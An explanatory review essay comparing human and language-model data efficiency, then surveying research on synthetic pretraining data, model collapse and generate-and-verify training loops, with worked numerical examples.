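Larger models need less text, and the brain is larger than any model. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with a model's 5 trillion parameters. The LessWrong post compares 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. By these estimates, the brain is 15 to 20 times larger, if a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter.

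Patel replies that, under the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would reduce the text needed by less than a factor of ten. Patel infers that people are on a different scaling curve.

The formula is weak evidence about brains, though. It recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, while a brain that has encountered 260 million tokens (200 million words) has nearly 400,000 synapses per token. If each synapse counts as a parameter, that is about eight million times as many parameters per token as the formula recommends. The best Slowrun models had 18 parameters per token. Nobody has trained a network close to the brain's ratio, so the formula may not hold there. Still, size would have to reduce the data needed by a factor of many thousands to close the gap, and no experiment so far suggests that it does. Brain size also has only a small effect among people, so it is unlikely to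 explain the gap on its own. Gwern notes that children can lose a large part of the brain early in life and still develop surprisingly well.

Model size probably matters more for driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles using the company's software. According to the LessWrong post, the computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. That is thousands of times fewer than the number of synapses in a brain, so the companies have to compensate with more data.

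Byrnes answers that the gap is real even after allowing for a teenager's experience. He argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years watching videos, reading and exploring virtual worlds, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what the car companies did. The post gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. This is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment, and two years is still far more than 20 hours.

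### Choosing what to learn, and going over it again

A child can ask questions, while a model in pretraining takes whatever text comes next. In theory, being able to ask can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 1 and 1,024 and can learn whether any given number lies above it. To be certain of the cut-off, it needs ten answers if it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, but about 1,500 on average if the numbers are drawn at random.

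Caroline Rowland and colleagues published a framework in 2025 that centres on this kind of learning. As the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics summarises it, children learn language quickly because of how they learn, not how much language they receive. They crawl towards new toys, point at things and put them in their mouths, and each new ability gives them new ways to get information. They see, hear and touch things at the same time, so a child hears "cup" while holding one. Caregivers also respond to what the child does. The framework brings together evidence from several fields, but it doesn't estimate how much each advantage reduces the number of words a child needs.

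Gwern is unimpressed by what children choose to do. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and when they explore a game they seem to act largely at random. As a child, Gwern spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit to hear the sound effect. This is a fair objection to the idea that children are near-optimal experimenters. It is a weaker objection to the idea that help from other people makes children more data-efficient, because a parent who names the thing a baby is looking at has chosen what to teach.

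Attempts to give small models some of these advantages have had little success so far. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither training on dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to produce a good conversational partner. This may only mean that learning from transcripts of conversations is a poor substitute for taking part in them.

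People also go over experiences in memory, including during sleep. The LessWrong post compares this with game-playing programs that learn a model of their environment and practise inside it. One of them, EfficientZero V2, reached a median score 1.29 times the human baseline on 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It beat people on 15 of the games but failed badly on some others, mostly those that reward long and careful exploration. In Private Eye, it scored 100, while people scored nearly 70,000.

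Byrnes doubts that replay explains much about people, because someone absorbed in a memory is usually not attending to anything else, so replay replaces new experience instead of adding to it. Even if a person went over every word ten times, the total would be only 2 billion words by adulthood, a ten-thousandth of 20 trillion. But replay is a legitimate way to get more from a fixed body of text, since it uses computation and no new data. The experiments on repeated text showed that rereading has limited value for present models, so a brain that gets more from replay must be doing something other than rereading.

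### Two educated learners

The gap in data efficiency between models and humans seems to vanish after pretraining. A frontier model can often use unfamiliar software correctly after reading its documentation once, and it can pick up a new notation from a single example. The LessWrong post argues that the fair comparison is between a person and a pretrained model, because a person learning a new skill also has years of preparation. Gwern makes a similar point with a test in which models learn to translate an unknown language from one grammar book.

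Patel disagrees about what happens after pretraining. Laboratories employ hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have, to write worked examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. A common training method also has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

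Both descriptions are accurate, because they concern different kinds of learning. Models learn quickly from their context and slowly through changes to their parameters, as the experiments with invented facts also showed. A model loses what it learned from its context when the conversation ends, unless someone trains the model on it, whereas a person's learning lasts and has usually become skill after a few months at a job.

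Comparing an educated person with a trained model also leaves out how much text each needed to reach that point. The person needed 200 million words or fewer, while the model needed tens of trillions of tokens. The objection is a good reason to reject the most shocking comparisons between trained people and blank networks, but it doesn't affect the comparison of total text.

### Models raised on a child's share of words

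The cleanest way to remove the difference in quantity is to train a model on as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, has one track with 10 million words and another with 100 million, about as many as a child has encountered by the age of twelve or thirteen. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth edition with a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese. Since 2025 the rules have allowed ten passes over the text, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that they set no limit on computation.

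The usual test of grammar gives a model two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs near the gate are asleep" and "The dogs near the gate is asleep". The model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, reviewed the best models from the first three editions along with related work. Models trained on child-sized data generally still scored below people on these tests. Making the text more like what children hear had mixed effects, as did sorting it by hand from simple to complex. Orderings based on the model's progress worked better. The 2025 winner on 10 million words adjusted which words were hidden during training so that it trained less on easy ones. Its training text contained no speech addressed to children.

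The results overstate the models' data efficiency in some ways. Ten passes over 100 million words expose a model to a billion words, and Bazin and colleagues point out that the organisers never properly justified treating this as a stand-in for human memory. The test also measures only which of two sentences a model prefers, whereas people can judge one sentence by itself. The 2024 winner took a third of its text from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a large language model. Training on such text is distillation from a far larger corpus, and the same applies to TinyStories, the machine-written children's stories that Frank mentions as a promising way round the shortage of transcripts.

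So models may be able to learn grammar from much less text than developers give them, though not quite as little as children need. A twelve-year-old can do much more than recognize correct sentences, and the competition's main tests barely measure those other abilities.

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore on and off between six months and two years of age. The network learned to associate words with the video frames that accompanied them. When tested, it picked the picture that matched a word from four options about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is good evidence that a fairly general network can learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, without innate knowledge of objects. But the network learned only a few dozen nouns, such as "ball" and "car",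 while the child went on to learn to talk.

### Gwern's hypothesis

Gwern proposes that brains and language models are at opposite ends of a trade-off between memorising and generalising. A language model is small relative to its training data, and it lowers its loss by storing facts and shallow regularities. It can sometimes recite a page after seeing it once, which almost no person can do. Gwern suggests that this memorising leaves the model stuck in a solution that works well on familiar text but fails in odd ways elsewhere.

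In this view, a brain is extremely large for the amount it reads, and it learns in big steps that keep disrupting what it has stored. It performs badly for years and forgets nearly all of its early childhood, but it eventually learns simpler and more general rules because arbitrary details do not survive the disruption.

Gwern takes the idea partly from grokking. A small network trained on arithmetic may first memorise every example and get all new problems wrong. If training continues for long enough, with pressure to keep the parameter values small, the network sometimes learns the actual rule and starts getting new problems right. Gwern suggests testing the hypothesis by training networks with at least 10 trillion parameters on a small but very diverse dataset for relatively few steps. The size of the steps would repeatedly rise and fall.

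Gwern rates the hypothesis "unlikely", and nobody has run the test. Some later results lend it some support, such as the strong weight decay that helped Kim and colleagues' largest models and the rising and falling step sizes of Mandal and colleagues. But those methods needed many passes over the text, whereas Gwern proposes few steps. Grokking takes so long even in toy problems that, as Gwern says, waiting for it in a full-sized language model would be impractical.

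### Data or algorithms

Patel thinks AI research has mostly not narrowed the gap in data efficiency between models and people. In Patel's view, models have improved because developers trained them on more and better data, including expert examples and the practice tasks of reinforcement learning. One piece of evidence is that developers of open models catch up with the leaders within months. They can copy a leading model's outputs through its public interface but not its training tricks, so Patel infers that the data must matter more.

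This argument is flawed because a student model trained on a better model's outputs gains from whatever made the teacher good, which may have been a clever algorithm. The ease of copying shows that a model's outputs can transfer its ability, but not where that ability came from.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, seems to give the opposite account. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the main supporting evidence: most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also wrote on social media that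 better algorithms had raised capability with the same or less compute.

Kaplan and McCandlish compare algorithms with compute, while Patel compares data with model design. If a laboratory filters its text better and then reaches the same score with a tenth of the compute, Patel would call this progress in data, but someone who divides progress into compute and everything else would call it algorithmic. Patel and Han measured gains of 12 times from data and 3.7 times from model recipes, which were largely independent and so multiply to about 44 times. The whole gain could count as algorithmic progress under the broader definition, even though most of it came from data.

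Gains from reinforcement learning raise the same problem. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The ten-point gain came after pretraining, but it could support either side because Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making data.

Researchers still disagree about how much model design has contributed at the frontier. Patel and Han's experiments used at most 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs but a lot in large ones. Patel and Han acknowledge this, and they also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to store some low-quality data.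 Their ratio of 12 to 3.7 could therefore be quite different at full scale.

Pachocki (2026) reports OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. More compute, more text, better text or a better learning method could each produce such a drop, so these losses don't settle how far models are from human data efficiency.

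Neither account measures data efficiency, which is how much a learner learns from a given amount of text. A model can become cheaper to train while needing more text. Patel and Han note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends for their size, because a smaller model costs less to run. Developers have had good commercial reasons to use data inefficiently, so the lack of progress towards human efficiency is weak evidence that such progress is hard.

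### What the human case proves

Human adults show that a learner can reach high general ability from a few hundred million words, and probably from tens of millions, so general intelligence does not require trillions of words.

This does not prove that present methods can do the same. The best experiments have cut the amount of text needed by a factor of about ten, so if the gap is 100,000-fold, a factor of 10,000 remains. The LessWrong post predicts that familiar ideas will close most of it but require more computation, while Byrnes expects that closing it will take an undiscovered kind of learning algorithm. Part of the remaining factor is surely an artefact, since a model that had to know only what one person knows could learn from less text. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

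We can also infer little from humans about how much can be learned from text alone. Every person who learned from so few words could act on the world and feel the result, and had other people who responded to them. This includes deafblind learners, who learn language through touch, usually from someone who spells words into their hands while they hold the things those words describe.

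## What limits synthetic data made from the same sources?

Synthetic text can carry facts as well as patterns if a language model (the generator) writes it from human documents. If the generator was trained only on the same corpus, its text adds no information about the world, but it can restate facts in forms that are easier for a learner with limited computation to use.

### Four ways to make new text from old

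Suppose a town history records that Anna Holm was born in 1871 and that the bridge opened on her twelfth birthday, which together date the bridge. A few pages later, it describes the bridge as nine years old in the summer of 1892.

The simplest method is rephrasing, in which the generator rewrites the document, perhaps in the style of an encyclopedia, and the student (the model that learns from the data) is trained on both versions. In principle this adds only varied wording, but that can matter a lot because a rewrite may mention the bridge before Anna Holm, which helps against the reversal curse.

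Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, introduced EntiGraph, which makes the generator write about connections within a document:

1. The generator lists the document's entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For each pair and each set of three, it writes a passage about how they are related according to the document.

A document with 50 entities has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, so a short text can yield a large amount of synthetic text. A generator asked to relate Anna Holm to the bridge may well write that the bridge opened on 3 May 1883. The student model is then trained on an explicit statement of something the document only implied.

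The latent-thoughts method, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds reasoning that a document's author left out. The generator receives a document split in two and writes the reasoning that leads from the first part to the second. Before the passage about 1892, for example, it could insert a note that Anna turned twelve in 1883, so the bridge was nine years old. The student then trains on the steps before the conclusion, which is an easier order to learn from.

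Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining uses connections between documents. Ordinary training treats each document separately, so a model may never connect a research paper with the program that implements it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, trained a model to write such companion documents:

1. A search program finds pairs of documents in the corpus that are similar but not near copies.
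2. A model that has already trained on the corpus learns to write one document of a pair when given the other.
3. This model receives documents picked at random and writes a new companion for each.
4. A fresh model trains on the original and new documents together.

The search reduces the document pairs in a large corpus to a manageable number. But it would probably have missed the connection Swanson found between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, because the articles on the two subjects were not similar overall.

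### EntiGraph on 265 books and articles

Yang, Band and colleagues tested EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens about them, or 350 for every original token. They trained Llama 3 8B on this synthetic text and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without access to the source texts. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original Llama scored 60.4% when it could search the source texts while answering, so training on the synthetic text produced about 80% of the improvement that search did.

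Training Llama on the books themselves made it worse. The researchers suspect that so much repetition of a narrow set of texts harmed its general English, and that the books presented each fact in too few ways. Adding rephrased books raised accuracy much more slowly than adding EntiGraph text, and the researchers stopped rephrasing at 38 million tokens. A generator soon repeats itself if it only rewords a text, but a new combination of entities gives it something different to write about.

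### Thirty-two versions of the same document

The Llama model in that experiment had learned a great deal before it trained on the books. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, instead trained student models from scratch. The study followed up their 2025 work on weight decay and ensembles and again used 200 million tokens of web text. The generator, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rewrote each of 164,000 documents up to 32 times as an encyclopedia article. They trained 300-million-parameter students on mixtures of real and synthetic text, tuned the settings for each mixture, and measured loss on ordinary web text.

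| Training text | Gain in data efficiency | Improvement on three easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real text only, repeated | 1 | – |
| With 32 rephrased versions of each document, shuffled | 1.48 | 5% |
| With the 32 versions joined into one long document | 1.64 | 6% |
| With 32 passages of reasoning inserted into each document | 1.80 | 9% |

These gains are relative to a strong baseline that already uses repeated passes and well-tuned weight decay. By the researchers' formula, the standard recipe would need about 1.7 times as much text to match that baseline. Relative to the standard recipe, the inserted reasoning is equivalent to about 3 times as much text, somewhat less than the 3.75 times for the best ensemble in their earlier work.

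Shuffled rephrasing lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, but the improvement levelled off at around 32 versions. The researchers don't expect more versions to help much.

Joining the versions requires no extra generation. The joined text, which the researchers call a megadoc, is about 24,000 tokens long. The student's context window of 4,096 tokens holds five or six versions, so it can use the earlier ones to predict the next. This seems to teach it to make better use of context. Loss fell more on long computer science papers than on web text. Training on megadocs also outperformed training on shuffled versions for documents of about 600 tokens or fewer, so the benefit isn't limited to long texts.

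Students did slightly better when the original came after its rewrites within a megadoc. A rewrite usually has less detail, so predicting the original from it means filling in what is missing, while producing a rewrite from the original mostly means leaving things out. Kim and colleagues suspect that the harder direction teaches more, as it did for the chess models that saw the final position before the moves.

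Length mattered mainly because it allowed more training. The best megadocs beat shuffled rewrites by 0.02 in loss with 4 generated passages per document and by 0.07 with 32. With 32, the best settings for megadocs used about five times as many training steps and 32 passes over the real text instead of 16, without overfitting. With the settings that suited shuffled rewrites, megadocs still did better, but their advantage no longer grew as passages were added. Megadocs therefore work partly as weight decay does, by letting a student train longer on the same text before it starts to memorise.

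Inserted reasoning gave the largest gain and used fewer synthetic tokens than rewriting, with an average of 424 tokens per inserted passage and 708 per rewrite. The researchers also worry most about distillation with this method. Their instructions asked the generator to include "any missing background knowledge", which it can get only from its own training.

### The best share of synthetic text

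The largest comparison of synthetic and real text is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta and several other institutions. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They generated the synthetic text with Mistral 7B, which rewrote web pages in the style of an encyclopedia, turned them into questions and answers, or wrote textbook chapters from keywords.

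At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text alone, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. The best share of synthetic text in the mix was about 30% for encyclopedia-style rewrites. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% at small scales and rose at larger ones.

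The speed-up of 5 to 10 times probably overstates what a developer would gain today. The web text was unfiltered, so rewriting also cleaned up badly written pages, and developers can get some of that benefit by removing those pages instead.

The 30% isn't a general rule either. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best mixture for shuffled rewrites was 75% synthetic, and megadocs did best at 90%, the highest share tested. The difference is probably due to how scarce real text was. Every web page in Kang and colleagues' mixtures was new to the model, so synthetic pages replaced fresh human text. Kim and colleagues had only 200 million real tokens, so a synthetic page replaced a seventeenth pass over the same page. Yang, Zhang and colleagues got their best results with 37.5% synthetic text in a smaller experiment and 12.5% in a larger one, though they tried only a few shares. Both experiments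 repeated the real text more than ten times, so scarcity can't be the only factor.

Rewriting seems to require a certain level of ability from the generator, beyond which a better model adds little. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrite the same pages for a 1-billion-parameter student. Rewrites by the 8-billion-parameter model were consistently better than those by the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion-parameter model gave no further improvement, and its encyclopedia-style rewrites were slightly worse for the student. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which describes a commercial rephrasing system, also reports that the quality of the rephrasing model did not predict the quality of the data.

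### How much of the gain is distillation?

If synthetic text helped mainly by passing on the generator's knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama should have been the best generator, since it contains the most knowledge. Its text helped no more than the other generators' text, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a faithful rewrite can add little knowledge, and a small student model trained on 5 billion tokens could not have learned much of it anyway.

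The question matters especially for Kim and colleagues because their generator had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the student's real text contained. They had little choice but to use a generator trained on more data, because a model trained on 200 million tokens can't reliably follow an instruction to rewrite a document. They acknowledge the problem and argue that distillation doesn't explain all of the gain.

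One of their arguments is that the synthetic text lowered loss by at least 0.06 more for a student with 1.5 billion parameters than for one with 300 million, although the larger student was better to begin with. If the gain depended on how far the generator, Llama, was ahead of the student, the larger student should have gained less. But both students were so far behind Llama that the larger one's lead hardly narrowed the gap, and a larger student can absorb more of the generator's knowledge.

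The ensemble results also have two possible explanations. Rephrasing, megadocs and inserted reasoning each lowered the estimated loss of a very large ensemble by at least 0.12. Self-distillation, in which students learn from the output of a model trained on the same 200 million tokens, did not lower it at all. The researchers conclude that rewriting provides something that ensembling does not. However, self-distillation was also the only method in the study whose generator had seen no outside text, so it would be expected to fail if the gains came from outside knowledge. The self-distilled text was also not a rewrite of anything, so the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

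Better evidence comes from an experiment that used the same model as generator and student. Kim and colleagues report that Suhas Kotha and two co-authors had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite the books and articles from the EntiGraph experiment, then trained it on 840 million tokens of its own rewrites. Its accuracy rose by 16.6 percentage points, compared with at most 3.5 from rereading the originals. EntiGraph achieved almost exactly the same gain with GPT-4 Turbo as the generator, though Kotha's experiment used nearly twice as many tokens and started from a different version of Llama. So rephrasing can improve accuracy more than the EntiGraph paper suggested, even when no stronger model writes the text.

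But that experiment shows only that a capable model can learn a few more books by rewriting them, not that a model could have become capable that way. A model has to learn a lot from its corpus before it can write useful rewrites of it. When a Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote the rewrites, they helped little and sometimes did harm.

EntiGraph's scores help separate GPT-4's knowledge of the books from its skill at reading them. GPT-4 answered 51.3% of the questions without seeing the books, so it already knew something about them and may have passed some of that knowledge on to the student. The student scored 56.2%, higher than GPT-4, so it must have learned from the books as well. GPT-4's skill at working out how the entities were related was still an outside contribution. Yang, lead author of both the EntiGraph and the bootstrapping papers, explains in the dissertation *Continually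 Self-Improving AI* (2026) that concern about distillation from GPT-4 motivated the bootstrapping work, which uses no stronger teacher.

In the smaller of the two bootstrapping experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens but had access to only 10 billion tokens of real text. When the real text was simply repeated, the model averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. Adding 75 billion tokens of synthetic companion documents raised the average to 50.0%, and training on 200 billion tokens of fresh human text raised it to 53.2%. The synthetic documents therefore provided 42% of the improvement from having 20 times as much real text. In the larger experiment, with 50 billion real tokens and a trillion in total, they provided almost half, but the improvement itself was only 0.8 points.

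Bootstrapping comes very close to learning from a fixed corpus alone, except that it used a small outside model, from the Qwen family, to identify similar documents. That model generated no text, so it can't have added many facts, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that their own model's internal activations could replace it. Their comparison also matches only the number of training tokens and doesn't count the compute used to write the new documents.

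*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on about 5 million tokens of its own output. The model improved for a while at reasoning, mathematics and code, whereas training on the same amount of ordinary text did not help. On grade-school mathematics, samples unlike the test questions worked as well as similar ones. The training seems to have drawn out abilities the model already had more than it taught new ones.

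*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* reports much larger gains from SynPro, which rewards generators for text that is well written, faithful to its source and useful to the current student model. It updates the generators whenever the student stops improving. Judged by test performance, SynPro gave three students with 0.4 to 2 billion parameters 3.4 to 5.2 times as much effective text as repetition did. Two of the three beat models trained on the same total amount of fresh human text.

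The reward for faithfulness limits how many outside facts enter the synthetic text, but the generators started from another group's finished model, and outside models judged their output. The measure of usefulness relied on FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. This may have favoured text formatted much like the multiple-choice tests, so the result is weaker evidence of how much more the students learned from the documents themselves.

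| Experiment | Generator | Same data only? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: rephrasing, megadocs, inserted reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | No |
| Kim and colleagues: self-distillation | Model trained on the same 200 million tokens | Yes |
| Yang, Band and colleagues: EntiGraph | GPT-4 Turbo | No |
| Kang and colleagues | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 models | No |
| SynPro | OLMo2 1B Instruct, with outside judges | No |
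| Yang, Zhang and colleagues: bootstrapping | Model trained on the same corpus | Almost: an outside model chose the pairs |
| Llama rewriting books for itself | The student itself | Yes, counting Llama's earlier training as part of the data |
| Qwen training on its own output | The student itself | Yes, counting Qwen's earlier training as part of the data |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that in distillation, text from a strong teacher can be up to seven times as effective as real text, but that the student's progress soon slows as it approaches the teacher's level. A generator trained only on the student's corpus avoids this limit, but it helps the student less at first.

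### Invented facts

Generators make mistakes, and a model trained on their text may learn them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues show an article their model wrote from a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego. The poster complained that one café had good beans but average baristas who could not make an excellent espresso. The synthetic article described the same café as a stand-out with amazing baristas, and added that nearly half of the city's coffee shops were on a single avenue.

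An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The generator also went off topic in 25.6% of documents in the smaller experiment and 7.8% in the larger one. A generator that has learned from more text evidently makes fewer mistakes.

The students still improved, even on trivia questions, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points in the smaller experiment. One explanation is that the mistakes mostly varied from one rewrite to the next, while the true facts recurred in the real documents. The mistakes could then cancel out, as they did for the chess models trained on weak players' games. A mistake that the generator makes consistently would not cancel out. If it mixes up two people with the same name, all 32 rewrites of a document may mix them up too.

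### Model collapse

Synthetic text also tends to be less varied than human text. As a small example, *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an undated essay, describes asking Anthropic's Claude four times for a short story about a historical event and getting three stories about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Giving the generator a different source document each time largely avoids this repetition, which is one reason all four methods for rewriting a corpus start from real documents.

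The loss of variety can build up when each new model trains on the previous one's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this process in 2024 and called it model collapse. Rare examples disappear first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

Suppose the real data are the heights of ten people from a population with a variance of 100 square centimetres. A model estimates the mean and variance from these ten heights and generates ten new ones, and the next model learns from those alone. The heights in a small sample lie closer to their own average than to the population's, so the estimated variance shrinks by a tenth per model on average:

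100 → 90 → 81 → 73 → …

The tenth model's estimate averages 35 and the twentieth's 12. The standard statistical correction for this bias doesn't prevent the collapse. Each model's chance errors pass to the next, where they can't be detected, so the variance still typically shrinks by about 11% per model. Words can also be lost. A word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 words, and once it is gone, later models can't recover it.

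Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers don't throw away their human text. Suppose each model learns from the ten real heights together with everything that earlier models generated. The tenth model's estimate then averages 85, and the average never falls below 84, however many models follow. Each new batch makes up a smaller part of the data than the last, so its errors matter less. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, where the error stays below a fixed limit if data accumulate but grows with each generation if new data replace the old.

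Later work mostly agrees. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and reports that several studies have reduced it by accumulating real data.

*Context Collapse* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites the "strong model collapse" result of Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data stops a model from improving as its dataset grows. (Kang and colleagues give 1% for the same work.) The result may not apply to language models in general, because the theory concerns simplified regression models and the language experiment used a small model trained on children's stories.

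A fixed share of synthetic text would barely hurt an ideal learner. Suppose 30% of documents are synthetic, and the learner predicts the mixture perfectly. It gives each real document at least 70% of the probability that a perfect model of human text would give, because at worst the other 30% goes to documents that no human would write. Its loss on a whole document is therefore at most log₂(1/0.7), or about half a bit, higher than the perfect model's. Strong collapse therefore comes from the limits of the learner, not from information that the synthetic text destroys.

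Kang and colleagues tested the prediction at a larger scale and got a mixed result. Rephrased text caused no deterioration, and their fitted curves predict that most mixtures would reach a lower final loss than web text alone. But textbook-style text raised the loss in many areas, much as the theory predicts, especially with small datasets. Synthetic text also had a slightly narrower vocabulary. Models had high losses on words that were common in the tests but rare or missing in their training text, such as the Danish "hvor". The experiments covered only one generation of synthetic data, so they can't show what would happen after ten.

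### What more rewriting cannot add

Even a generator that made no mistakes and lost no variety would eventually run out of things to write. Yang, Band and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this limit. Each entity is a point, and each relation stated in the source is an arrow from one point to another. To write a passage, the generator picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of arrows from the first to the second. If it finds one, the student learns how the first entity relates to every other entity on the chain.

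Suppose the source states λ relations per entity on average, placed at random among a large number of entities. The share of all possible relations that the student ends up knowing then approaches

(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

With 1,000 entities and two stated relations for each, the source contains 0.2% of the possible relations. Here ρ is about 0.20, so the student eventually learns about 63% of the possible relations, more than 300 times as many as the source contains. No chain connects the other 37%, so the student can't learn them however much synthetic text is generated from the source.

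The model also explains the diminishing returns. Almost every passage contains something new at first, but later most repeat relations that the student has already learned, so progress slows until it stops. A curve of this shape fits EntiGraph's accuracy closely up to 455 million tokens. The 63% figure shouldn't be taken literally, because real relations don't always combine. For example, Anna Holm may have known the mayor, who knew the bishop, without ever having met the bishop herself.

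Rewriting a source also adds no evidence for its claims. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that Anna's brother misremembered the date in his letter about the bridge. After 32 rewrites of the letter, the chance is still one in ten. A learner that treated the rewrites as independent reports would become almost certain of the date, and ordinary training doesn't mark them as copies. The experiments on rewriting measured loss and accuracy, so they don't show how much false confidence rewriting creates.

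Rewriting also cannot supply observations that are missing from the text. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that this is especially a problem in science, because failed experiments, decisions about what to measure and discussions with colleagues seldom reach the web. A generator can invent a plausible record of them, but often only a real experiment can show whether an invented result is true.

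## How far can a model go by generating answers and checking them?

In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer within seconds or minutes, whereas exposing an invented laboratory result may require laboratory work. A verifier is any procedure that judges whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a suite of tests. With a good verifier, developers can discard a generator's mistakes before any model trains on them.

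### The loop

1. The model writes many attempts at each problem.
2. The verifier accepts or rejects each attempt.
3. Training makes the accepted attempts more probable.
4. The improved model tries again, often on harder problems.

In the simplest version, the model trains on the accepted attempts as if they were ordinary text. Developers now more often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which also makes rejected attempts less probable. A common form compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, those 4 become more probable and the other 12 become less probable. If all 16 fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

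The loop therefore needs some chance of success to start with. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering correctly on each attempt, 1,000 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 63% of the time, and 3,000 attempts will about 95% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, 1,000 attempts will include a correct answer only 0.1% of the time.

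Partial credit can help a model learn to solve problems it almost never solves in full. If a proof has five steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time, a complete attempt succeeds once in 100,000 tries. If the verifier can check each step separately, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 50 in total. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect on programming puzzles that a model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Rewarding programs for each test they passed let the model learn from partly correct programs, and its success rate rose sharply after a long plateau.

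### Where the information comes from

Picking the one right answer from about a thousand equally likely candidates takes 10 bits of information. The model gets these bits through computation, by generating answers and having a verifier check them. Whether the bits are new information depends on the verifier. A proof checker's results add none if the training text already contains the checker's rules. An answer key written by an expert adds some of what the expert knows, and a laboratory test adds a fact about the world.

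Verifiers also make mistakes, and those matter most when correct answers are rare. Suppose the verifier accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, the share that is right is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

A verifier that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones works well only if the model is right often enough. If half of the model's answers are right, 99% of the accepted ones will be right. If one in a thousand is right, only 9% of the accepted ones will be, and the model will train mostly on errors.

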